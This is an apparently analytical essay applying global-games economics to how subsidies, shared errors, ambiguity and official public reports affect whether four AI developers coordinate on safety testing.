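Heijmans finds that an equal scheme costs no more than the best discriminatory one in the limit where uncertainty about payoffs vanishes. In the four-developer example with inaccurate signals, equal payments do better than paying developers in order, at least with a flat prior.

However inaccurate the signals are, the numbers of testing rivals that the four developers expect at their thresholds still add up to six, so the four thresholds and the four subsidies together add up to 220. Promised subsidies totaling 212 therefore always give an average threshold of 2. The equal scheme sets every developer's threshold at 2. Divide and conquer, with payments of 83, 63, 43 and 23, does nearly the same when signals are very accurate, but with a private error of 15 the thresholds spread to about −11, −2, 6 and 15. Evidence that the danger is slightly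 above 2 is no longer enough to make developer D, which receives the least, confident that the others will test.

A regulator that wants every developer to test above 2 can't accept D's threshold of 15. To keep all four thresholds at or below 2, it must promise at least 212, and only the equal scheme achieves this for exactly 212. Poor signals therefore give equal treatment a small advantage over schemes that would otherwise cost the same.

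### Errors that developers share

So far, each developer's error has been independent of the others'. In practice developers rely on similar tests and similar trends, so part of the error is common to all of them. Suppose this shared error has a standard deviation of c and nobody observes it. Repeating Morris and Shin's steps gives

**γ = (s²/t⁴) × (s² + t² + c²)/(s² + 2t² + 2c²)**

γ falls as c rises, so adding a shared error never creates multiple equilibria where there was only one, and it can remove them where they existed. With a private error of 60 and public uncertainty of 33, γ is 8.9. Adding a shared error of 120 lowers it to 6.0, just below the limit for uniqueness.

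The shared error affects a developer's estimate of the danger but gives the developer no information about whether its signal is higher or lower than its rivals'. It differs from the leaked signals that Mahdavifar and colleagues studied, from which a player learns something about what a particular rival has seen.

The total error in developers' signals is therefore a poor guide to whether the equilibrium is unique. In the third row of the first table, each signal has an error of 60, all of it private, and γ is 13.3. If the total error were still 60 but the private error were only 15 (with a shared error of about 58), γ would be 0.5. Each developer would know as little about the danger as before, but there would be only one equilibrium. If most of the error in real assessments is shared, as seems likely, the equilibrium could remain unique with much less accurate assessments than the total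 errors suggest. With a private error of 10, public uncertainty of 14 would be enough for uniqueness. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI developers, but it would be surprising if public information left less uncertainty than that about the cost of future lawsuits.

Shared errors make developers more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose the prior is flat, the threshold is 55, the true danger is 70 and each signal's error has a standard deviation of 13. Each developer then has about a 12% chance of skipping the test. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four skip is about 1 in 4,000. If the errors have a shared part with a standard deviation of 12 and a private part with a standard deviation of 5, that chance rises to about 5%. The chance that all four test also rises, from 59% to 78%.

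A subsidy gives some protection because a lower threshold leaves more room for error, but it can't correct the error. Heijmans points out that rational players would adjust for a systematic bias in their signals, but they can do so only if they know about it.

### Open disagreement about the danger

Developers might also disagree openly and keep disagreeing after hearing each other out. Kuhle (2013), in *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors*, studies a large population deciding whether to attack a status quo that falls if enough of them do. Each player has its own prior expectation about how strong the status quo is, and everyone knows how those expectations are distributed. If d is their standard deviation, the equilibrium is unique whatever the other details of the game when

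**t⁴/s² + d² ≥ 1/(2π)**

with everything measured in units of the range that has multiple equilibria. If d is above about 0.4, the condition holds even with worthless private signals. In the second and third rows of the first table, t⁴/s² is 0.0625, so disagreement of about 0.31 would be enough, or 19 in the developers' units. (The transfer is loose, because Kuhle's players are numerous and their payoffs jump when the status quo falls.)

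Kuhle calls the mechanism thinning out. Wide disagreement leaves few players with the moderate beliefs that would let them coordinate on either outcome. Suppose there are no private signals, and four developers put the danger at 90, 70, 50 and 30, with everyone knowing all four estimates. The first tests even if it has to test alone. The second needs one testing rival and now has one, the third needs two and has two, and the fourth needs three and has three, so the only equilibrium is for all four to test. If the estimates were 80, 60, 40 and 20, the developer at 20 would skip testing whatever the others did, and the others would then skip in turn, from the lowest estimate to the highest. With estimates of 75, 65, 55 and 45, nobody has a dominant choice, and both outcomes are possible.

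This works only if the developers don't learn from each other. If the first four treated their rivals' estimates as evidence as good as their own, they would all move to the average of 60, and skipping by every developer would again be an equilibrium. Public disagreement about AI risk could therefore make developers' behaviour easier to predict, as long as they keep their differing estimates.

### Surprises that everyone shares

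The normal distribution makes very large surprises extremely unlikely, which may be a bad assumption for a new technology. *Crises* (Morris and Yildiz, 2019) gives the shock that affects everyone "fat tails", so extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. Differences between individual players have thinner tails. Each player knows what acting is worth to it, but not how much of any surprise is common to all.

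Uniqueness depends on a player's rank belief, the probability it gives to another player having seen a lower value than its own. When a player sees a value moderately higher than it expected, it attributes part of the surprise to its own circumstances and expects others to have seen less. When the surprise is very large, it concludes that something has changed for everybody. It then can't tell whether its value is above or below the others', so its rank belief returns to one half. This is the uniform belief again, so the action that is best under that belief becomes the only reasonable one. After smaller surprises, several outcomes may remain possible.

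One of Morris and Yildiz's examples can be restated in the developers' units. Suppose individual differences never exceed 5 and there is an 80% chance of no common shift. Otherwise, the common shift could be any size. A developer that finds a danger more than 5 away from the public expectation knows that a common shift has happened. If everyone expected 50 and it finds 60, it must test, because 60 is above 55. If everyone expected 58 and it finds 60, it could reasonably test or skip. Whether a danger of 60 leads to a firm prediction therefore depends on what people expected beforehand.

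Large surprises don't always favour testing. If everyone expected 58 and the danger turns out to be 50, skipping is the only reasonable choice, though universal testing would leave all the developers better off. Morris and Yildiz also study changes over time, assuming that players repeat what the majority did last time for as long as that remains reasonable. A gradual fall from 0.5 to 0.35 in their units, equivalent to a fall in danger from 55 to 46 for developers, leaves nearly everyone acting, whereas a sudden fall to the same level can stop players from acting for a long time. Good news about safety might therefore end a custom of testing if it arrived all at once, even if the custom would have survived the same news arriving gradually.

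The result depends on the fat tails. With normal distributions and strong incentives to coordinate, a player whose signal is far higher than it expected concludes that most of the others saw lower signals, so doing nothing may be its only reasonable choice.

Morris and Yildiz justify fat tails by model uncertainty, in which people don't know how variable the common shock is. When they see a large surprise, they also learn that large surprises happen. This fits AI reasonably well, since jumps in ability have repeatedly surprised professional forecasters. The argument also assumes that a developer that finds something alarming in its own model will believe its rivals' models probably have the same problem, which is more doubtful. If it blames an oddity in its own training run, it will expect the others to skip testing. Morris and Yildiz raise a similar caution about their economic examples.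 The standard deviation of changes in national output is about 0.02, while that of shocks to individual firms' productivity is about 0.45, so, taken literally, their mechanism would apply only to extremely large common shocks.

### Signals of unknown quality

In all these models, players know how accurate their signals are. But a developer with a new kind of test may not know whether it is typically off by 15 or by 30. Economists call this kind of unmeasurable uncertainty "ambiguity". Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, studies players who consider a range of possible accuracies and judge each action by its worst case within that range.

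Ui's opening example shows how strong the effect can be. Investing in a project pays 2 if the project succeeds and −1 if it fails, and staying out pays 0. Success requires a good state, which has a probability of one half, and investment by more than two thirds of the players. Without signals, everyone investing and nobody investing are both equilibria. If each player instead gets a private signal that is right with an unknown probability between 50% and 100%, the only equilibrium is that nobody invests. A player with bad news stays out for fear that the signal is perfectly accurate. A player with good news also stays out, for fear that the signal is worthless, in which case half of the others have received bad news and will stay out.

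Ambiguity favours the action with a constant payoff, which Ui calls the safe action. Signals that players know to be poor instead favour whichever action looked better before anyone saw a signal, assuming that half of the other players act.

The difference can be large. Suppose the public expectation is 70 and the public uncertainty is 30. If developers know their private error is 15, they test on signals above about 43. If they know it is 30, they rely more on the worrying public expectation and test on signals above about 1. If they know only that the error is between 15 and 30, the threshold is the higher of the two, about 43, when skipping is the safe action, and the lower, about 1, when testing is.

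Ambiguity about the quality of private signals can also produce a single equilibrium where signals known to be poor would produce several, though that equilibrium may be unwelcome. In one of Ui's cases, converted to the developers' units, the public expectation is 49, and there are three equilibria when the private error is known to be about 190. If the error could be anything from 190 to 6,000, there is only one, and its threshold is so high that players almost never take the risky action.

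It isn't obvious which action is safe for an AI developer. In ordinary global games the question doesn't arise, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters. The example counts the danger as a benefit of testing, so the payoff from skipping appears not to depend on it. But that benefit consists of avoiding lawsuits and recalls, a risk that skipping leaves in place and testing largely removes. On this more natural reading, ambiguity about the danger favours testing. Ambiguity about rivals favours skipping, because a tester loses 25 to each rival that skips, while a skipper has only a gain of 5 per rival at stake. Neither action has a constant payoff, so Ui's theorem doesn't settle which one ambiguity favours overall.

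In financial crises, the effect of vague information depends on which choice is safe. In a currency crisis, the safe choice is not to attack, so vague information protects the currency. Ui suggests that Thailand's central bank delayed the collapse of the baht in 1997 by hiding how much of its reserves it had spent. When lenders decide whether to renew a loan, the safe choice is to take the money back, so vague information makes a crisis more likely. Ui also cites a two-player laboratory experiment that supported the theory. However, judging every action by its worst case is extremely cautious, and Ui expects weaker effects when players are less averse to ambiguity.

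Limited liability also matters here, because it can cap a developer's loss from skipping the tests at, say, 60, however vague its evidence about a catastrophe. Its worst case from testing is still that all three rivals skip and take 75 from it. Doubts about the quality of the tests are therefore more likely to make such a developer skip them, which is the opposite of what a regulator would hope for.

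## What public reports about danger do to testing

Governments, outside testers and the developers themselves can change what everybody expects the danger to be by publishing what they find. From a public report, a developer learns something about the danger and also learns what its rivals have just read. The report can therefore affect testing by more than its accuracy justifies. (The figures for the four developers remain illustrative.)

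### Why a public signal gets extra weight

The standard account of this effect comes from Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*. In their game, a large number of players each choose a number. They want to be close to the true state of the world, θ, and also close to each other. A player that chooses the number m receives

**−(1 − r)(m − θ)² − r(L − L̄)**

Here L is the average squared distance between m and the other players' numbers, and L̄ is the average of L over all players. The constant r, between 0 and 1, measures how much players care about matching each other. Matching is zero-sum, since one player can be closer to the others than average only if another is further away. The group's total payoff therefore depends only on how close the numbers are to θ.

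A player's best choice is a weighted average of its own estimate of θ, with weight 1 − r, and the average choice it expects from the others, with weight r. To predict their choices, it needs beliefs about their beliefs. Each further level of these beliefs is closer to the public signal, because everybody has seen that signal and nobody else has seen the player's private one. Suppose a player's private signal is 70, the public signal is 40, and the two are equally accurate. The player estimates θ at 55. It expects the others' private signals to average 55 too, so it expects their estimates to average 47.5, halfway between 55 and 40. It thinks that they expect an average estimate of 43.75. The next step gives 41.9, and the series converges to 40.

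Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private signal. A player that cared only about the state would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, players give it

**α/(α + β(1 − r))**

If α is 1, β is 10 and r is 0.75, the public signal gets a weight of 0.29 instead of 0.09. The players are still rational, since each correctly predicts what the others will do.

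The bias reverses when players want to differ from each other. Morris and Shin show that such players rely too heavily on their private signals. If testing is a strategic substitute, as in a race for a shared prize, developers may therefore react too little to a public report.

### When a more accurate report does harm

When players put extra weight on the public signal, any error in it moves all their choices in the same direction. The table shows the average squared gap between the numbers players choose and the true state, calculated from Morris and Shin's formulas with the private signal's precision set to 10 and r set to 0.75.

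| Public precision | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no report) | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.133 |
| 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.068 |

Publishing a poor report makes the players' choices about a third worse than publishing none. Raising the report's precision from 1 to 1.25 makes them very slightly worse still (from 0.1327 to 0.1333), and more precision helps only beyond 1.25. More accurate private signals always help. Morris and Shin mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly figures made markets too volatile.

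Many people took this as an argument for official secrecy. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, objected that such harm is rare. More accurate public information can do harm only if r is above one half and the ratio of public to private precision is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is at most one-eighth, when r is 0.75. Central banks spend far more on forecasting than any private firm, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones, so a public signal that imprecise seemed very unlikely.

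Svensson also found that a public report is better than none only when its precision exceeds β(2r − 1). This threshold is always below the private precision, and is half of it when r is 0.75. At that value of r, if private signals typically miss by 5 units, a public report is better than none as long as it typically misses by no more than about 7. Improving a report is harmful only if the report typically misses by more than about 14.

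In their published reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions. They noted that the hurdle for publishing is high when r is close to 1, and that the original game assumed independent errors. They gave an example in which private signals share an error and a central bank has two sources, one contaminated by that error and one independent of it. If the contaminated source is otherwise perfect and contains the error at full strength, a report combining the two is twice as precise as the independent source alone. But when r is 0.5, the combined report leaves an average squared gap of 0.389, compared with 0.347 for the independent source alone and, by the same method, 0.5 for no report. Svensson thought it more sensible to assume that the contaminated source contains the shared error at half strength, in which case the combined report does better.

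Svensson's argument about resources is weaker for AI than for central banking. A government may have more experts on some dangers than a developer has, but the developer has the model, its training data and records of its internal incidents. An outside report could easily be less accurate than what the developer already knows. Developers also probably make many of the same mistakes, and a government report built on the benchmarks they already use would repeat those mistakes with official authority. It may therefore be better to pay for a different kind of test, even a somewhat less accurate one.

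### Whether matching each other is useful

The zero-sum payoff from matching matters at least as much as the accuracy of the signals. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, compare how much players want to match each other with how much matching would be best for the group. Players want to match too much in Morris and Shin's game, but too little in an economy where one firm's investment makes other firms' investments more productive. In that economy, a more accurate public signal always raises welfare, even though it can make total investment more volatile.

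Angeletos and Pavan separate two effects of new information. It makes people's forecasts more accurate, and it changes how correlated their errors are, which the paper calls commonality. Public information increases commonality and private information reduces it. Accuracy and commonality both raise profits when firms compete by setting prices. When firms compete by choosing quantities, accuracy still raises profits but commonality lowers them, so sharing information doesn't necessarily help the industry.

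*Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* (Hellwig, 2005) reaches the opposite conclusion to Morris and Shin, using a model in which firms set prices without knowing the money supply exactly. Public announcements can make output more volatile because firms react strongly to them, but they also reduce waste by bringing firms' prices closer together, and this benefit always outweighs the harm from volatility. More accurate private information can do harm by spreading prices out. Firms already give public announcements more weight than their accuracy justifies, but a planner would want them to give even more.

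Testing looks more like the investment case than like Morris and Shin's game. Each additional developer that tests is worth 25 to every rival that tests and 5 to every rival that skips, so no developer gains at another's expense. The developers therefore have too little reason to coordinate on testing, and a public report that helps them coordinate could be valuable.

But accurate information can also stop developers from testing. Angeletos and Pavan find that when players would choose badly even with perfect information, making them better informed may lower welfare. In the example, where outsiders gain four times as much from a test as the developer does, suppose the developers expected a danger of 90 and would all have tested. A report proving that the danger is 20 would make them all skip testing, even though universal testing would be worth 90 per developer at that level.

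### An official report before the decision to test

Players in the 2002 game choose numbers that they can adjust slightly in response to slightly different news, and the game always has a single equilibrium. Testing is a yes-or-no decision, which the game doesn't directly describe, so the limit of one-eighth doesn't carry over. Public signals still get extra weight in yes-or-no decisions, an effect Morris and Shin had measured in their earlier work on global games.

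Suppose that each developer's private error has a standard deviation of 15, and that the only other evidence is an official report with an error of 30. If the report says 55, a developer tests when its own signal is above 55. What happens if the report is one unit higher? Purely as evidence about the danger, that unit offsets a fall of 0.25 in the private signal. But the developer also knows that its rivals have read the report and are more likely to test, so its threshold falls by about 0.78. The ratio between the two, about 3.1, is the publicity multiplier. At the middle of the range it equals

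**(1 + (t²/s²)√(γ/2π)) / (1 − √(γ/2π))**

where s is the private error, t is the public one and γ is the number that determines whether the equilibrium is unique.

The next table shows what larger differences do. The chances of testing are for a single developer when the true danger is 55.

| Official report | Threshold if the report were only evidence | Actual threshold | Chance of testing if only evidence | Actual chance of testing |
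|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62.5 | 77 | 31% | 7% |
| 43 | 58 | 64 | 42% | 27% |
| 55 | 55 | 55 | 50% | 50% |
| 67 | 52 | 46 | 58% | 73% |
| 85 | 47.5 | 33 | 69% | 93% |

An alarming report of 85 would get nearly every developer to test, while a reassuring report of 25 would lead nearly all of them to skip testing, although the danger is the same in both cases. In this example testing is socially worthwhile whenever the danger is above 2, so developers' strong reaction is useful when the report is alarming but harmful when it is reassuring. A regulator can't avoid the harm by publishing only the alarming results, because developers would learn to treat the lack of a report as good news.

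A more accurate report has a larger multiplier. If the report's error falls from 30 to 20, the multiplier rises from 3.1 to about 7.5. If the error is below about 17, the developers' game can again have several equilibria when the report is close to 55.

The report can affect whether developers test even when they give it little weight as evidence. Suppose private signals have an error of only 0.5, while an official report of 50 has an error of 3. The report then gets less than 3% of the weight in a developer's estimate, yet developers don't test unless their estimates are above about 76. If the danger is 58, every developer knows it is very close to 58. But because the report was lower, each thinks its rivals' signals are probably slightly lower than its own, which is enough to discourage all of them from testing.

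Some evidence for this kind of effect comes from advertising. Morris and Shin describe Michael Chwe's study of Super Bowl advertising, which costs more per viewer than advertising to smaller audiences. The advertisers who pay this premium sell products that people want more when others buy them too, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer. Battery sellers have less reason to care whether viewers know what others have seen. The evidence is indirect, because Chwe had to judge which products belong in which group.

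A subsidy can keep reports of low danger from discouraging testing. With the errors in the table, an official report of zero danger would make an unsubsidised developer skip testing unless its own signal was above about 93. With the equal subsidy of 53, the threshold after the same report is about 4. The subsidy already makes testing worthwhile at low danger if about half the rivals test, so news that rivals are less likely to test does much less to discourage it.

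Publishing also has drawbacks that appear later. Morris and Shin point out that players who rely on a public signal have less reason to gather private information. A developer that expects a government report might do less early testing. Morris, Shin and Tong add that a central bank that steers the market's beliefs learns less by watching the market, because those beliefs increasingly reflect the bank's own views. Similarly, if all four developers test after an alarming report, the regulator can't tell whether their private evidence was alarming too.

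One possible compromise is to inform only some of the players. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016) describes earlier work by Cornand and Heinemann in which a central bank sometimes does best by giving very accurate information to only part of its audience. Hüning and Meub add the possibility that the others learn the information later, from the media or by watching the informed players. The informed players anticipate this and react even more strongly to the news, so the best share to inform is smaller than the earlier work suggested. With only four developers, a briefing for two could reach the other two very quickly, so a regulator that relied on partial secrecy would need to be confident that the information would not leak.

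### Signals from what developers do

Developers create public signals when they publish their results. Suppose each of the four has a private error of 5 and all of them publish their findings. If their errors are independent, the average of the four results is typically off by only 2.5, but no developer has any private evidence left. If that average is between 25 and 85, universal testing and universal skipping are both equilibria again, as they were when the danger was common knowledge. This needn't be bad, since laboratory groups whose members all saw the same number tended to coordinate slightly better. But a regulator can no longer use the theory to predict which equilibrium will occur. The terms on which outside assessors publish therefore affect how predictable testing is, as well as how much the public learns.

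A rival's visible decision to test or release its model is also a public signal, and it makes the next developer more likely to do the same. Suppose a developer's own signal is 50, and it sees a rival that follows the threshold of 55 hold back its model for testing. The rival's signal must have been above 55, and was probably about 59, so the developer's estimate of the danger rises to nearly 55. The developer also knows that one rival will test, so it gains by testing if the expected number of testers among the other two is at least about 0.5. If the rival had released its model at once, the developer's estimate would have fallen to about 49, and it would need to be almost sure that both of the others will test in order to gain by testing.

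*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) shows that this kind of signal reverses a central result of the theory. In its model, players trade a financial asset and then decide whether to attack something like a currency peg. The asset's price depends on their combined private information, plus some random noise. When private signals become more accurate, players trade on them more aggressively, which makes the price a more accurate public signal. Halving the error in private signals cuts the error in the price to a quarter of what it was.

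In their game, a single equilibrium requires the private error to be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the public error. If the public signal is fixed, sufficiently accurate private signals guarantee a single equilibrium. If it comes from a price, halving the private error divides the limit by 16, which makes the condition harder to meet, and sufficiently accurate private signals guarantee several equilibria.

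Angeletos and Werning get the same result when players see a noisy measure of how many others are attacking. The error in the public signal then falls in proportion to the error in the private signals, which is still fast enough for the result to hold. They also describe a version in which a late group sees roughly what an early group did, so that nobody has to react to choices made at the same moment. That is fairly close to developers watching each other's release dates.

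The result depends on how well the public signal reflects private knowledge. Angeletos and Werning show that if the asset's value is only loosely connected to the state of the world, some noise stays in the price however good the private signals are, and a single equilibrium returns in the limit. Share prices are probably only loosely connected to AI danger. Alphabet's share price depends mostly on matters unrelated to the safety of its next model, so developers can't learn much about that model from it. Release dates are more informative, though a late release might have other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. If developers continue to watch each other closely, better internal tests could make their behaviour harder to predict.

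### A subsidy that reveals what the regulator knows

A regulator that worries about the effects of publishing might prefer to keep its findings secret and use them to set policy. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) finds that central banks' ability to act on the economy directly considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's case against disclosure. However, others can see the regulator's action and work out why it was taken.

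*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies this problem with a central bank that defends a currency peg. The peg falls if the share of speculators who attack is larger than the peg's strength. The bank knows this strength, but each speculator observes it with a private error. An attack pays 1 if the peg falls, minus a cost that the bank can increase, for example by raising interest rates. If the bank has to set this cost before it learns the peg's strength, there is a single equilibrium, in which the peg falls when its strength is below 1 minus the cost. Raising the cost from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore lowers this threshold from 0.5 to 0.3.

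If the bank can set speculators' cost of attacking after learning the peg's strength, there are many equilibria. Suppose this cost is normally 0.5, the bank can pay 0.2 to raise it to 0.7, and the errors in speculators' private signals have a standard deviation of 0.1. In one equilibrium, speculators ignore the bank's choice. The bank then has no reason to raise the cost, and the peg falls whenever its strength is below 0.5.

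In another equilibrium, speculators give up when they see the cost rise to 0.7. The bank raises it when the peg's strength is between 0.2 and about 0.37, because a weaker peg isn't worth the expense of defending and a stronger one faces only a small attack. Raising the cost therefore shows speculators that the peg is strong enough to be worth defending, so they give up, and the peg falls only if its strength is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.5, its survival depends on how speculators happen to interpret the bank's action.

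Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the bank's policy works only if speculators expect it to. Many equilibria can remain even if each speculator sees the policy with a private error, so keeping the exact policy secret wouldn't necessarily help. For the same reason, they suggest that an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund could do more harm than good if it reveals that a country's finances are weak enough to need one.

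A testing subsidy could run into similar trouble, though the analogy is loose, since developers are not attacking the regulator. Suppose the government runs its classified benchmark and then decides whether to offer a subsidy. It has little reason to pay if the danger is so high that everyone will test anyway, or so low that a test isn't worth its cost. An offer would therefore suggest that the danger is between these levels, where developers' choices depend most on what they expect of each other. If they all read the offer as a warning and expect their rivals to do the same, a small subsidy could be enough to get them to test. If they read it as evidence that the government expects rivals to skip testing, the same sum could have little effect. The absence of an offer would also give developers information about the danger, and could wrongly reassure them.

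The early commitment that Heijmans requires avoids these problems, but it also prevents the regulator from using what it learns later. A legislature might try to keep some flexibility by setting a formula in advance, such as a larger payment whenever the benchmark score passes a stated level. Developers then wouldn't have to guess at the regulator's motives, because it would have no discretion. But each payment would still reveal the benchmark result, and so would affect testing in the same way as an equally accurate official report. The National Security Agency's decision that a model is a "covered frontier model" could also have this effect if rivals heard about it. A fixed subsidy is simpler, and in the example a subsidy of 53 is large enough to keep developers testing even after a discouraging report.

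### Public signals in the laboratory

Experiments support the prediction that people give public signals extra weight. In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) based their experiments on the 2002 game, so each participant's best choice was an average of the true state and what they expected others to choose. They found that participants, on average, gave the public signal more weight than the private one, and that this weight increased when matching the others mattered more.

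The reaction may be weaker than the theory predicts. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019), in which participants also decide which information to acquire, found effects in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. Baeriswyl and colleagues attribute this partly to participants who gave too little attention to public disclosures and partly to limited reasoning about what others would do.

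Limited reasoning can change whether a report is harmful. In the earlier case with a public precision of 1, a private precision of 10 and r at 0.75, suppose each player assumes that the others simply report their best estimates of the state. Each player then gives the public signal a weight of 0.15, about a third of the way from the 0.09 used in the best estimate to the equilibrium weight of 0.29. The average squared gap is 0.095, slightly better than the 0.100 with no report, whereas the report would make fully strategic players worse off.

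Executives at AI companies might reason further than students do, since they have staff to think about rivals and much more money at stake. Whether they pay attention to the same reports could be the larger uncertainty. A technical report that one developer studies and another ignores isn't a public signal in the theory's sense, because the first developer can't assume the second has read it. A regulator that wants a warning to change what developers expect of each other would do better to deliver it to all of them together than to post it on a website.
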